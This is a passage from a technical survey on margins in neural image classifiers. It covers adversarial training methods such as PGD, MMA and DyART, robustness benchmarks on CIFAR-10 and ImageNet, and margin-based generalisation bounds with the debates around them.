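max loss(x + δ, y; θ), over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

No one can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so PGD approximates it. Starting from a random change within the limit, PGD repeats the step

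δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∇ loss)),

where η is the step size, the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, and "clip" brings every entry of δ back to between −ε and ε. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Xu and colleagues, adversarial training used ten steps of 2/255 with ε = 8/255. Each weight update then needs ten extra gradient computations.

The loss contains no distance, but minimising it still enlarges margins. Take a linear classifier whose weights have the l1 norm ‖w‖₁. After the worst attack, an image with an l-infinity input margin of R has an output margin of

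‖w‖₁ (R − ε).

As with the earlier point (4, 2), scaling up the weights cannot make this positive if R is smaller than ε, so training has to move the boundary.

Adversarial training uses the same ε for every image, no matter how far the image is from the boundary. In a deep network, one update can also move the boundary towards some vulnerable images while moving it away from others. These two weaknesses led researchers to include the margin in the loss.

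### Penalising a small first-order margin

Elsayed and colleagues (2018) added a penalty to the cross-entropy loss for every image whose estimated margin is below a target γ. For an image of class y, the penalty is the sum, or in another version the maximum, over the other classes j of

max{0, γ − Rⱼ}, with Rⱼ = (z_y − zⱼ) / ‖∇z_y − ∇zⱼ‖.

Rⱼ is the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary with class j, using the same dual norm as before. The penalty is zero once every estimate reaches γ. For a misclassified image, at least one Rⱼ is negative, so the penalty exceeds γ and also pushes the network to correct the mistake. The same formula works for margins at a hidden layer, with gradients taken with respect to that layer's activations.

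The method makes a second approximation when it updates the weights. Differentiating the denominator would require second derivatives of the network, which are expensive, so Elsayed and colleagues treat it as a constant. The linear classifier with the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 10 shows what this changes. The point (4, 2) has an l2 margin of 10/5 = 2, and here the first-order estimate is exact. The gradient of the margin with respect to the two weights and the bias is:

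- (0.8, 0.4, 0.2) if the denominator is held constant;
- (0.56, 0.08, 0.2) if it is not.

Suppose an update changes the weights and bias in proportion to (3, 4, −10), which only scales them up. The first gradient gives a margin growth rate of 0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 2. The second gives a rate of zero, which is correct because the boundary stays where it is. Training with a constant denominator can therefore keep raising the logits without moving the boundary.

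### Seeking each image's own margin

Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2020) replaced the fixed ε of adversarial training with a separate distance for each image. In *MMA Training*, short for max-margin adversarial training, the aim is to minimise

max{0, d_max − R(x)}

summed over the correctly classified images, where R(x) is the input margin and d_max is a cap beyond which a larger margin earns nothing. Misclassified images get the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

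The method searches for the shortest change that takes the image to the boundary, then updates the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss at that point, rather than differentiating R(x) directly. With two classes, the loss at the boundary is always ln 2 ≈ 0.69, because both have a probability of one half. Lowering it puts the point inside the correct class, so the boundary must move outwards.

How far the boundary moves also depends on the slope of the output margin there. Xu and colleagues point out that MMA treats this slope as a constant, so its updates do not follow the true gradient of the margin. They also object that MMA gives all correctly classified images equal weight, however small their margins.

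Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, argue that ordinary training raises the smallest margin to reach high accuracy but lowers the average margin, which makes the network less robust. They therefore add a term to the loss that rewards a large average margin.

### Dynamics-aware robust training

DyART, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives priority to small margins and uses an exact formula for their gradient. Its loss is the average cross-entropy plus λ/n times the sum of h(R) over the correctly classified images in a batch of n, where

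h(R) = exp(−αR)/α if R < r₀, and 0 otherwise.

The formula for the boundary's speed relative to an image also gives the gradient of this cost with respect to the weights:

∇_θ h(R) = h′(R) · ∇_θφ(x̂) / ‖∇ₓφ(x̂)‖.

φ is the output margin, x̂ is the boundary point nearest to the image, and the norm is again the dual norm. In the linear example, x̂ is (2.8, 0.4), so the gradient of R itself is (2.8, 0.4, 1)/5 = (0.56, 0.08, 0.2), which is the correct value. Elsayed and colleagues' method, with a constant denominator, evaluates the same expression at the image (4, 2) instead of at the boundary.

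The factor h′(R) = −exp(−αR) makes an image's influence on the update shrink exponentially as its margin grows. This effect was mild in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, which used α = 3 and a threshold of r₀ = 16/255 ≈ 0.063. An image with a margin just below the threshold still had exp(−0.19) ≈ 83% of the influence of an image on the boundary. In another experiment, weighting all margins below the threshold equally gave 83.9% clean accuracy and 49.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 85.6% and 50.0% for α = 8.

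Finding x̂ with FAB is slow, because each iteration needs a gradient for every class. DyART avoids this by replacing the largest wrong logit with a smooth approximation,

(1/β) ln Σ exp(βzⱼ), summing over the wrong classes j.

This value is never below the largest wrong logit, and with ten classes and β = 5 it exceeds that logit by at most (ln 9)/5 ≈ 0.44. The "soft" boundary it defines lies slightly closer to the image than the real one. The distance to the soft boundary is therefore a lower bound on the input margin, if the search finds the nearest point. With this boundary, each iteration needs one gradient, however many classes there are. DyART starts with a burn-in of ordinary training because only correctly classified images have a margin to enlarge.

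Xu and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, a convolutional network. The comparison included TRADES, which adds a penalty for differences between the network's predictions on original and perturbed images. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for several limits on the l-infinity size of the perturbation.

| Method | Clean accuracy | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
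| Adversarial training | 85.65% | 79.08% | 53.20% | 16.12% |
| TRADES | 82.92% | 77.69% | 54.28% | 21.59% |
| MMA | 83.22% | 74.24% | 44.02% | 13.78% |
| DyART | 85.55% | 79.21% | 54.69% | 20.79% |

DyART had the highest robust accuracy at 8/255, but it beat adversarial training by only 1.5 percentage points and TRADES by 0.4. Other choices mattered more than the training method. With a different normalisation layer and half as many epochs, adversarial training reached only 46.27% at 8/255, and DyART reached 50.03%.

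DyART reduced the conflicting boundary movements that motivated it. In one training step on an ordinarily trained network, adversarial training moved the boundary towards 29.2% of the images with margins below 4/255, while DyART moved it towards 15.3%. This measurement covers a single batch, so it does not show how much the reduction contributed to the final robustness.

### Which parts of the margin methods work?

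Brooks and colleagues tested parts of these methods on VGG-16, a convolutional network, using l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 to CIFAR-10 images. They started with Elsayed and colleagues' loss, applied only to pixels and the strongest wrong class, and then added parts of DyART. For each version, the table shows the network that did best against APGD-CE, an improved form of PGD designed to raise the cross-entropy loss. AutoAttack combines APGD-CE with a version of PGD aimed at chosen wrong classes, FAB, and a gradient-free search.

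| Training loss | Clean accuracy | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| First-order margin | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
| First-order margin, burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| First-order margin, burn-in, exponential cost, λ = 25 | 85.15% | 26.78% | 0% |
| First-order margin, burn-in, exponential cost, λ = 1,000 | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| FAB margin | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
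| FAB margin, soft boundary | 85.26% | 25.70% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

Almost all of the robustness that the best first-order version shows under APGD-CE is false. AutoAttack finds the boundary within 8/255 of nearly every image, including almost all of those where APGD-CE failed to find it. With APGD-CE alone, this version would look far more robust than DyART. DyART's results under the two attacks are almost equal, so its robustness does not depend on a weakness in one attack.

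The constant denominator may explain the false robustness, because raising the logits shrinks the gradient that APGD-CE follows. Brooks and colleagues did not report the size of the logits, so this explanation is untested.

Replacing the first-order estimate with FAB did not help either. FAB usually measures the distance to the boundary more accurately, but networks trained with it did no better under AutoAttack and did worse under APGD-CE. Training also requires the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights, which an accurate distance does not provide. Brooks and colleagues suspect that DyART succeeded because it calculates this gradient more accurately.

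The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of the gradient, because no version combined the older gradient with all of DyART's other ingredients. The benefit that Brooks and colleagues attribute to the exponential cost is uncertain too, because it appeared only when they raised λ from 25 to 1,000, and they did not try λ = 1,000 without the exponential cost. DyART's 33% is well below the 55% that Xu and colleagues obtained, but Brooks and colleagues used a smaller network, VGG-16, and left out the weight averaging that Xu and colleagues used.

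### Flatter losses and thicker boundaries

Since adversarial training also flattens the boundary, researchers have asked whether flattening alone would make a network robust. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2019) penalised the curvature of the loss as a function of the pixels. This differs from the curvature of the decision boundary, but penalising it also limits how quickly a small change to the image can raise the loss.

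Their analysis uses a quadratic approximation of the loss around an image. Suppose that the loss has slope g at the image and must rise by c before the prediction changes, and that its largest curvature in any direction is ν. The l2 length of the smallest successful change is then at least

(√(g² + 2νc) − g) / ν.

For g = 1 and c = 1, this lower bound approaches 1 as the curvature ν approaches zero. It falls to 0.5 at ν = 4 and to 0.25 at ν = 24. If the loss is strongly curved, an adversarial example can therefore lie close to the image even when the slope of the loss there is small.

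Computing the curvature in every direction would be too slow, so the method penalises

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where ℓ is the loss, h is a small step size and z is a unit vector in the direction of the gradient's signs. The penalty is large if the gradient changes quickly in that direction. It takes far less computation than a ten-step attack and made ordinary networks much more robust, though less so than adversarial training. Lower curvature therefore accounts for only part of the benefit of adversarial training.

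Yaoqing Yang, Rajiv Khanna and colleagues (2020) proposed another measure, boundary thickness, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*. They draw a line from an image to an adversarially changed version that the network assigns to another class. Thickness is the length of the part of this line where the difference between the two classes' probabilities stays within a chosen range, averaged over many images. The network's confidence changes gradually across a thick boundary.

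Thickness and the input margin can change independently. In the linear example, the difference between the two probabilities rises from 0 to 0.75 as the score rises from 0 to ln 7 ≈ 1.95. The thickness for this range, measured at right angles to the boundary, is 1.95/5 = 0.39. Multiplying the weights and bias by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 but doesn't change the boundary or any input margin.

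Yaoqing Yang and colleagues found that several training methods that improve robustness also thicken the boundary. They thickened it deliberately by blending training images with pure noise and giving the noise its own class. But thickness depends on the scale of the logits, so a thicker boundary is not necessarily further from the images.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

Robust networks are usually less accurate than ordinary ones on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust networks with published results for ordinary networks. The table gives the average difference in clean accuracy where there was a result for exactly the same architecture.

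| Dataset and attack limit | Networks compared | Difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 41 | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 9 | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity 8/255 | 10 | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 30 | −8.5 points |

These differences do not measure the effect of adversarial training alone, because the robust and ordinary networks also differed in their training data and schedules.

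Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021) attribute part of the loss in accuracy to needlessly large margins. In *Helper-based Adversarial Training*, they measured the distance to the boundary along the directions in which an ordinary network was easiest to fool. Adversarial training increased these distances by much more than was needed to resist the attack. For example, if an attacker can move an image by 3 units, a boundary 4 units away is enough. If the boundary is 8 units away, images of another class that are 6 units away might fall on the wrong side.

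Their remedy adds "helper" examples to adversarial training. The method doubles the adversarial change to an image and labels the result with the wrong class that an ordinary network gives to the adversarial example. This helps keep the boundary from moving further out in that direction than necessary.

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public collection of robust networks tested with AutoAttack, and it reports results that are consistent with the argument. A small residual network trained with helper examples and artificially generated images had 86.86% clean and 57.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A network with the same architecture, also trained on generated images but without helper examples, had 83.53% clean and 56.66% robust accuracy. The training procedures may have differed in other ways.

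Other researchers have built on the idea. Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, found a way to produce helper examples with little computation. Adding them raised clean accuracy without lowering robust accuracy, including in methods that prevent robustness from declining late in training. *Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (2022) argues that a larger ε gives more images excessive margins. Adversarial examples made from images near the boundary then cross far into another class's region, where they mix with that class's ordinary images.

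An experiment with DyART's threshold r₀, which stops training from enlarging margins that are already big enough, gives some further support. When Xu and colleagues lowered r₀ from 24/255 to 20/255 on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, clean accuracy rose from 45.3% to 46.4% and robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 17.4% to 17.6%. Robust accuracy for larger changes, at 16/255, fell from 5.6% to 5.3%.

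The fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described suggest a different reason for the drop in clean accuracy. Suppose that a robust feature identifies the correct class for 95% of images, and a fragile one does so for 98%. A classifier that uses only the fragile feature is more accurate on clean images but fails under attack, while one that uses only the robust feature is 95% accurate in both cases. The second classifier loses three points of clean accuracy because it ignores useful evidence, so adjusting excessive margins would not recover them.

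The amount of clean accuracy lost in adversarial training also depends on the amount of training data. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real and generated images. With real images alone, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the images came from a generator, the figures were 94.4% and 73.8%. Much of the apparent conflict between accuracy and robustness in this network therefore came from a shortage of data. This fits the finding that CIFAR-10's classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

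Even with plenty of data, there can still be a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues varied the weight that TRADES gives to robustness. Raising it from 2 to 3 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 94.4% and hardly changed robust accuracy (71.2% to 71.3%). Raising it to 6 lowered both, to 93.1% and 70.7%.

### How robust are the best networks?

A very large convolutional network from 2024, WideResNet-94-16, has the highest CIFAR-10 robust accuracy in the published tables of Croce and colleagues, 73.71% at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so about 20% of the test images are classified correctly but lie within 8/255 of the boundary. In 2019, the best-known version of TRADES had 53.08% robust accuracy.

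Bunzel lists a modified version of the same WideResNet-94-16 at 75.28% robust accuracy, but the RobustBench tables list that version at 73.10%. The tables omit a larger vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 epochs, which reached 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy.

On ImageNet, the highest robust accuracy in the RobustBench tables is 59.68%, with 78.62% clean accuracy. This is for changes of up to 4/255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10. The result comes from *MIMIR* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which first trained a transformer to reconstruct images from adversarially changed versions with parts missing. Larger transformers trained on web-scale image collections have since exceeded earlier ImageNet records by about 11 percentage points.

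Much of the progress has come from larger networks and more data rather than new margin losses. Xu and colleagues raised DyART's robust accuracy from 54.69% to 63.89%, and its clean accuracy from 85.55% to 93.69%, by adding generated images while keeping the same WideResNet-28-10 architecture. Among the older methods, MMA targets each image's own margin most directly, but its robust accuracy of 41.44% is the lowest among the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in the RobustBench l-infinity table, although it used a smaller network than most.

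A boundary can also be far from the test images but not where people would draw it. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures, each classified differently by a pair of networks drawn from four robust ImageNet networks. Sixty people then chose between the pair's two classes. Exactly one network in each pair could match any given answer, so the average match rate had to be 50%, and each of the four networks was close to that. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They matched 67.3% of people's choices on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

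## What do margin-based generalisation bounds prove?

Margin-based bounds prove that a network will make few errors on new images if its margins are large enough, given the size of its weights and its training set. For most networks in use, the upper limit they place on the error rate is above 100%, so the theorems are correct but do not explain why these networks generalise. Most of the theorems also concern the output margin rather than the distance from an image to the decision boundary.

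### Why counting parameters fails

A generalisation bound states that, with high probability over the random choice of training images, the test error is at most the training error plus a complexity term. If that term is 1 or more, the bound is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1.

The term is small for a network chosen before anyone has seen the images. With 99% probability, the true error rate exceeds the rate measured on n random images by at most √(ln 100 / 2n), or 1.5 percentage points for 10,000 images. This guarantee doesn't apply to the training images, because training selected the network to fit them. The usual solution is a bound that holds simultaneously for every network that training could have selected. With N possible networks, the term becomes √(ln(100N) / 2n).

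A perceptron for MNIST with two hidden layers of 100 units and no biases has 89,400 weights. If each is a 32-bit number, ln N is about two million, and the complexity term for 60,000 training images is 4.1. A more refined count uses the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that networks of a given architecture can label in every possible way. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) note in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* that the VC dimension of ReLU networks is roughly the depth times the number of weights. This gives a term of about 2, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both terms grow as the network gets wider, although wider networks often generalise better.

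Bartlett and colleagues point out that a better count would not help, because large networks can also fit random labels. With ten classes, a network trained on random labels has a training error of 0 and a test error of 0.9, so a valid complexity term must be at least 0.9. If the term depends only on the architecture and the number of images, it has the same value for a network trained on real labels, so it is also at least 0.9 there. A useful bound must therefore depend on something that differs between the two networks, such as their weights and margins.

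### The spectrally normalised bound

Bartlett and colleagues proved that, for any output margin γ > 0,

test error ≤ (share of training images with an output margin of at most γ) + about B·R / (γ√n).

Here n is the number of training images and B is their typical l2 length. "About" hides constants, logarithms and a small term for the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. R is the spectral complexity of a network with L layers:

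R = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s_L) × (Σ (bᵢ/sᵢ)^(2/3))^(3/2).

- sᵢ is the spectral norm of layer i's weights, the most that the layer can stretch a vector. The product is a Lipschitz constant for the whole network.
- bᵢ is the sum, over the layer's units, of the l2 length of each unit's incoming weights. The ratio bᵢ/sᵢ is small if the units are alike. For 100 units with weight vectors of length 1, it is 100 if the vectors are perpendicular and 10 if they are identical.

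The bound holds for every γ at once, so a few images with small or negative margins need not make it loose. A larger γ shrinks the second term but leaves more images with margins at or below γ. Multiplying all the weights by a constant changes γ and R by the same factor, so it cannot improve the bound.

The theorem also covers convolutional layers written as matrices, but the matrix repeats each filter at every position, which increases bᵢ. A layer that applies 64 filters of Euclidean norm 1 at 1,024 positions has a bᵢ of 65,536, whereas counting each filter once would give 64. For residual networks, bᵢ can measure how far the weights are from a reference matrix chosen in advance, such as the identity.

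### Where the two factors come from

The proof counts only networks that behave differently on the training images. It replaces the error with a "ramp" loss, which is 1 for output margins of zero or less and falls linearly to 0 at a margin of γ. If two networks' logits differ by much less than γ, their ramp losses are nearly equal, so one can approximate the other. A set of networks that approximates all the others in this way is called a cover, and its size is the covering number. A larger γ allows a coarser cover, which needs fewer networks.

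To cover a single layer, Bartlett and colleagues approximate its weights by an average of k very simple matrices, each with only one non-zero entry. The squared error falls as 1/k. For an error of ε, the logarithm of the number of stand-ins is about

(bᵢ × size of the layer's input / ε)²,

multiplied by the logarithm of the number of weights. The number of weights therefore hardly matters.

The layers before layer i can stretch its input by up to s₁ × … × sᵢ₋₁, and the layers after it can stretch the error from layer i by up to sᵢ₊₁ × … × s_L. Layer i therefore contributes bᵢ times every spectral norm except its own, which equals the product of all the spectral norms times bᵢ/sᵢ. The powers of 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the permitted error optimally among the layers.

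### Numbers for a small network

Suppose that the MNIST perceptron has weight vectors of length 1 and a spectral norm of 2 in every layer. Let the images have length 10 and let nearly all of them have an output margin above 10. The ratios bᵢ/sᵢ are 50, 50 and 5, so the second factor of R is 165 and the product of norms is 8. The complexity term, without constants and logarithms, is

10 × 8 × 165 / (10 × √60,000) ≈ 5.4.

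This is worse than the value of about 2 from counting parameters. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 170 million images. Bartlett and colleagues also give a version with explicit constants, in which the term is about 31,000.

Extra hidden layers of the same kind make the term grow exponentially if the output margin stays at 10:

| Layers | Product of spectral norms | Second factor of R | Complexity term |
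|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 165 | 5.4 |
| 5 | 32 | 433 | 57 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,399 | 5,800 |

If every layer stretched the images as much as it could, the output margins could grow as fast as the product and offset it. Real images are stretched less, so their margins don't keep up with the product and the bound becomes larger. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that any bound of this kind must include the product if it uses no other information about the weights.

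They used the theorem mainly to compare networks. In their AlexNet experiments, the product of norms kept growing after the generalisation gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed the growth. Output margins divided by the spectral complexity were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10, and those for CIFAR-100 were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Whether the bound is vacuous does not settle whether such quantities can rank trained networks more generally.

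### The PAC-Bayes version

Neyshabur and colleagues reached a similar bound using PAC-Bayes theorems, which limit the average error of a network when random noise is added to its weights. The complexity term in these theorems depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of noisy weights is from a "prior" distribution fixed before training. More noise makes the divergence smaller, so a network that tolerates a lot of noise gets a tighter bound.

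The output margin determines how much noise a network can tolerate. If the noise changes every logit by less than γ/4, the gap between any two logits changes by less than γ/2, so an image with an output margin above γ keeps its class. The theorem therefore applies to the original network as well as the noisy ones. How much noise meets this condition depends on the product of the spectral norms, because later layers can amplify noise in earlier ones.

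The result has the same factor B × s₁ × … × s_L / (γ√n) as before. The other factor is

L√h × √(Σ ‖Wᵢ‖_F² / sᵢ²),

where h is the width and ‖Wᵢ‖_F is the l2 norm of all the weights in layer i. For the small perceptron this factor is 217 instead of 165, so the complexity term is 7.1. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the final version of Bartlett and colleagues' bound is strictly better. The proof is simpler, though, and later work on non-vacuous bounds uses the same PAC-Bayes framework.

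### A bound that uses distance in pixel space

Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, used the l2 input margin itself. Suppose that every training image is at least γ from the boundary, and divide the space of images into cells no more than γ across. A new image that shares a cell with a training image of the same class then gets the right answer. Errors can occur only in cells that contain no such training image. With K cells, counted separately for each class, the generalisation gap is at most about

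√(2 ln 2 × K / n).

The numbers of weights and layers do not appear in the bound, but K grows exponentially with the dimension of the data. Shamir and colleagues approximated MNIST by a surface with 16 dimensions. If this surface were only four cells wide in each dimension, ten classes would give 43 billion cells, and the bound for 60,000 images would be about 1,000. Halving the margin would multiply the bound by 256. The tiny input margins of ordinary CIFAR-10 networks would make the bound far larger, yet these networks generalise well.

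The input margin is also hard to compute, so Sokolić and colleagues replace it with Lipschitz lower bounds. The tightest uses the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the pixels, and takes its largest spectral norm near the image. The product of the layers' spectral norms gives a looser bound, and the product of their Frobenius norms (the ‖Wᵢ‖_F above) gives an even looser one. For three 100-by-100 layers with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1, the spectral product is 1 and the Frobenius product is 1,000.

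### The all-layer margin

Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, replaced the product over layers with a sum by defining a new margin. They perturb every layer at once:

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖,

where fᵢ is the layer's function and hᵢ₋₁ is its already perturbed input. The all-layer margin m of an image is the smallest value of √(Σ‖δᵢ‖²) that makes the network misclassify it.

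For example, suppose the input is 1, the first layer multiplies by 2, the second multiplies by 3, and positive outputs are correct. The output margin is 6. The perturbed output is (2 + δ₁)(3 + δ₂) as long as the first factor is positive, so the smallest perturbation that brings it to zero is δ₁ = −2, δ₂ = 0. The all-layer margin is therefore 2.

For networks that classify every training image correctly, the test error is at most about

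(Σ Cᵢ / √n) × √(average of 1/m² over the training images),

where Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i alone. The sum appears because a small change to a layer's weights has the same effect as a suitable δᵢ. Changing the layers by amounts ε₁, ε₂ and so on, in spectral norm, changes m by at most √(Σεᵢ²), and no later layer amplifies this. A network that amplifies small changes still gets a worse bound, because its all-layer margins are smaller. But the amplification now counts only as far as it affects the training images.

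Wei and Ma say the all-layer margin is probably hard to compute exactly. For smooth activations, they derive a lower bound from the output margin, the sizes of the activations and the Jacobians between layers. They also perturbed the hidden layers in each training step to enlarge the margin. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the error of a WideResNet from 3.82% to 3.00%, and from 8.17% to 6.01% when 20% of the training labels were random. These gains support the training method, but they do not show that the bound is tight.

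Only one of the four bounds measures distance among pixels:

| Bound | Margin | Main source of looseness |
|---|---|---|
| Bartlett and colleagues | Output margin | Product of spectral norms |
| Neyshabur and colleagues | Output margin | Product of spectral norms, and width |
| Sokolić and colleagues | l2 input margin | Exponential growth with the data's dimension |
| Wei and Ma | Perturbation of all layers, relative to activation size | Complexity of each layer, small margins |

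### Bounds that grow with more data

Besides being loose, the spectral bounds do not always fall when the test error falls, as Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. They trained perceptrons with five layers of weights and 1,024 units per hidden layer on MNIST subsets of different sizes. They used one image per training step and stopped when 99% of the images had an output margin of at least 10.

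The test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training examples, but the bounds from Bartlett and colleagues and from Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as much data would make the error 3.3 times smaller and the bounds at least 6.6 times larger. The bounds grew because the product of spectral norms in their numerator increased roughly in proportion to n, which outweighed the √n in their denominator. The bounds scaled better with n when training used larger batches, so the growth is not inevitable.

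Nagarajan and Kolter blame uniform convergence, the method behind these bounds. It guarantees that training and test error are close for every network in a class at once. They constructed a linear classifier for which any such two-sided guarantee is vacuous, even if the class contains only classifiers that training produces.

Each input in their example has a signal part, which determines its class, and a noise part with very many dimensions. One step of gradient descent produces weights that contain the true signal plus the sum of all the training inputs' noise, with signs given by their labels. The score in favour of the correct class then depends on the input:

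- For a training input, the signal contributes 4 and its own noise about 32, so the score is about 36.
- For a new input, the noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the weights. The score is about 4, and the answer is almost always right.
- For a training input with its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the answer is wrong.

Reversed noise is as likely as the original noise, so the reversed training set is a typical dataset. The classifier has almost no test error but misclassifies every example in this dataset. A guarantee that covers typical datasets and all the classifiers trained on them must therefore allow for a difference of nearly 1 between test error and error on the dataset.

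A similar failure appeared in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The network classified new points well, but when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point straight to the other sphere and gave it the other label, it misclassified all of them. Near a training point the boundary bulged past the other sphere, while near random points it usually ran between the spheres. The boundary was therefore simple in most places, with small distortions around the training data. Image classifiers may have the same structure, but this remains a conjecture.

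### Replies to the objection

One reply is to apply uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained network. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the network's generalisation gap into three parts: the difference between the network's and the stand-in's test errors, the difference between their training errors, and the stand-in's generalisation gap. Only the last part needs uniform convergence. In the linear example, removing the noise from the weights gives a natural stand-in. The paper proved useful bounds this way for linear regression and for a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. Applying the method to a deep network would still require finding a suitable stand-in and showing that its training and test errors are close to the network's.

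*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) objects that the failure in Nagarajan and Kolter's construction is harmless, because the classifier does badly on the reversed dataset but well on new data. A generalisation bound only needs to rule out classifiers that do well on the training data but badly on new data. A one-sided bound, which limits how far test error can exceed training error, might therefore still work. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their proof does not cover one-sided bounds, but they argue that existing techniques, including PAC-Bayes, are in effect two-sided. Their result also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay.

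Glasgow, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails*, closed part of this gap. They proved that one-sided bounds fail too in two artificial settings, one linear and one with a two-layer network, if the bound must work for a whole family of data distributions instead of a single known one. Classical margin bounds also fail there, yet any classifier whose normalised margin is close enough to the maximum has almost no test error.

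A simplified linear case shows why "close enough" matters. Suppose the signal alone allows a margin of 1, and memorising the noise in the training inputs allows a margin of 0.58. The best combination has a margin of √(1² + 0.58²) ≈ 1.16. A classifier that only memorises noise has half this margin, but its error on new data is 50%. A valid bound proportional to 1/margin must therefore be at least 0.5 for the memorising classifier and at least 0.25 for the best one, which has twice the margin but whose true error can be close to zero.

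This result supports the idea that margins matter for generalisation, but it requires a margin close to the maximum. Gradient descent approaches the maximum margin very slowly, and in deep networks it may settle at a much smaller one.

### Non-vacuous bounds

Researchers have obtained bounds below 1 for neural networks by changing the network that the bound describes. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy chose the distribution of noisy weights to make a PAC-Bayes bound as small as possible. In the version of the theorem that Neyshabur and colleagues use, the complexity term for 60,000 images is below 1 only if the KL divergence is below about 7,500 nats (about 10,800 bits), or one bit for every eight weights in the small perceptron. The noise must therefore hide almost all the detail in the weights without ruining the accuracy.

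Compression works similarly. Storing the perceptron's weights in full gave a complexity term of 4.1. If someone could compress the network to a hundredth of its size without losing accuracy, the term would drop to 0.41. In 2019, Zhou and colleagues combined compression with PAC-Bayes to obtain non-vacuous bounds at ImageNet scale. However, *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) notes that these two approaches certify noisy or compressed networks rather than bounding the generalisation gap of a given trained network. They also do not show that a wide margin is why the original network generalises.

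Recent work tries to remove particular sources of looseness. Multiplying one ReLU layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but can alter the KL divergence. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds* (2025) examines whether accounting for such rescalings can tighten the bound. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) includes a bound for trained convolutional networks, but its main term contains the factor 416 ln(n)/√n. For 50,000 images this factor is about 20, so the rest of the term would have to be below 0.05 for the bound to be useful.

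*Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that a new bound can be exponentially tighter than a spectrally normalised one. This result only compares the two bounds with each other, so it does not establish how close the new bound is to a real network's generalisation gap.

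## Can margins predict which trained networks will generalise?

Some margins predict generalisation fairly well among small image classifiers, even though generalisation bounds based on margins are usually too loose to be useful. Researchers test this by training many networks, calculating a margin statistic from the training images alone, and comparing it with each network's measured generalisation gap. The best predictors among margins are hidden-layer margins and input margins measured only along the directions in which images vary most. Ordinary input margins and output margins do much worse.

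### Fitting the gap to hidden-layer margins

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) trained 756 convolutional networks: 216 nine-layer networks and 216 residual networks with 32 layers on CIFAR-10, and 324 residual networks on CIFAR-100. They varied the width, normalisation, weight decay and other settings, and trained some networks on data in which 20% of the labels were wrong. The generalisation gaps ranged from 1 to 75 percentage points.

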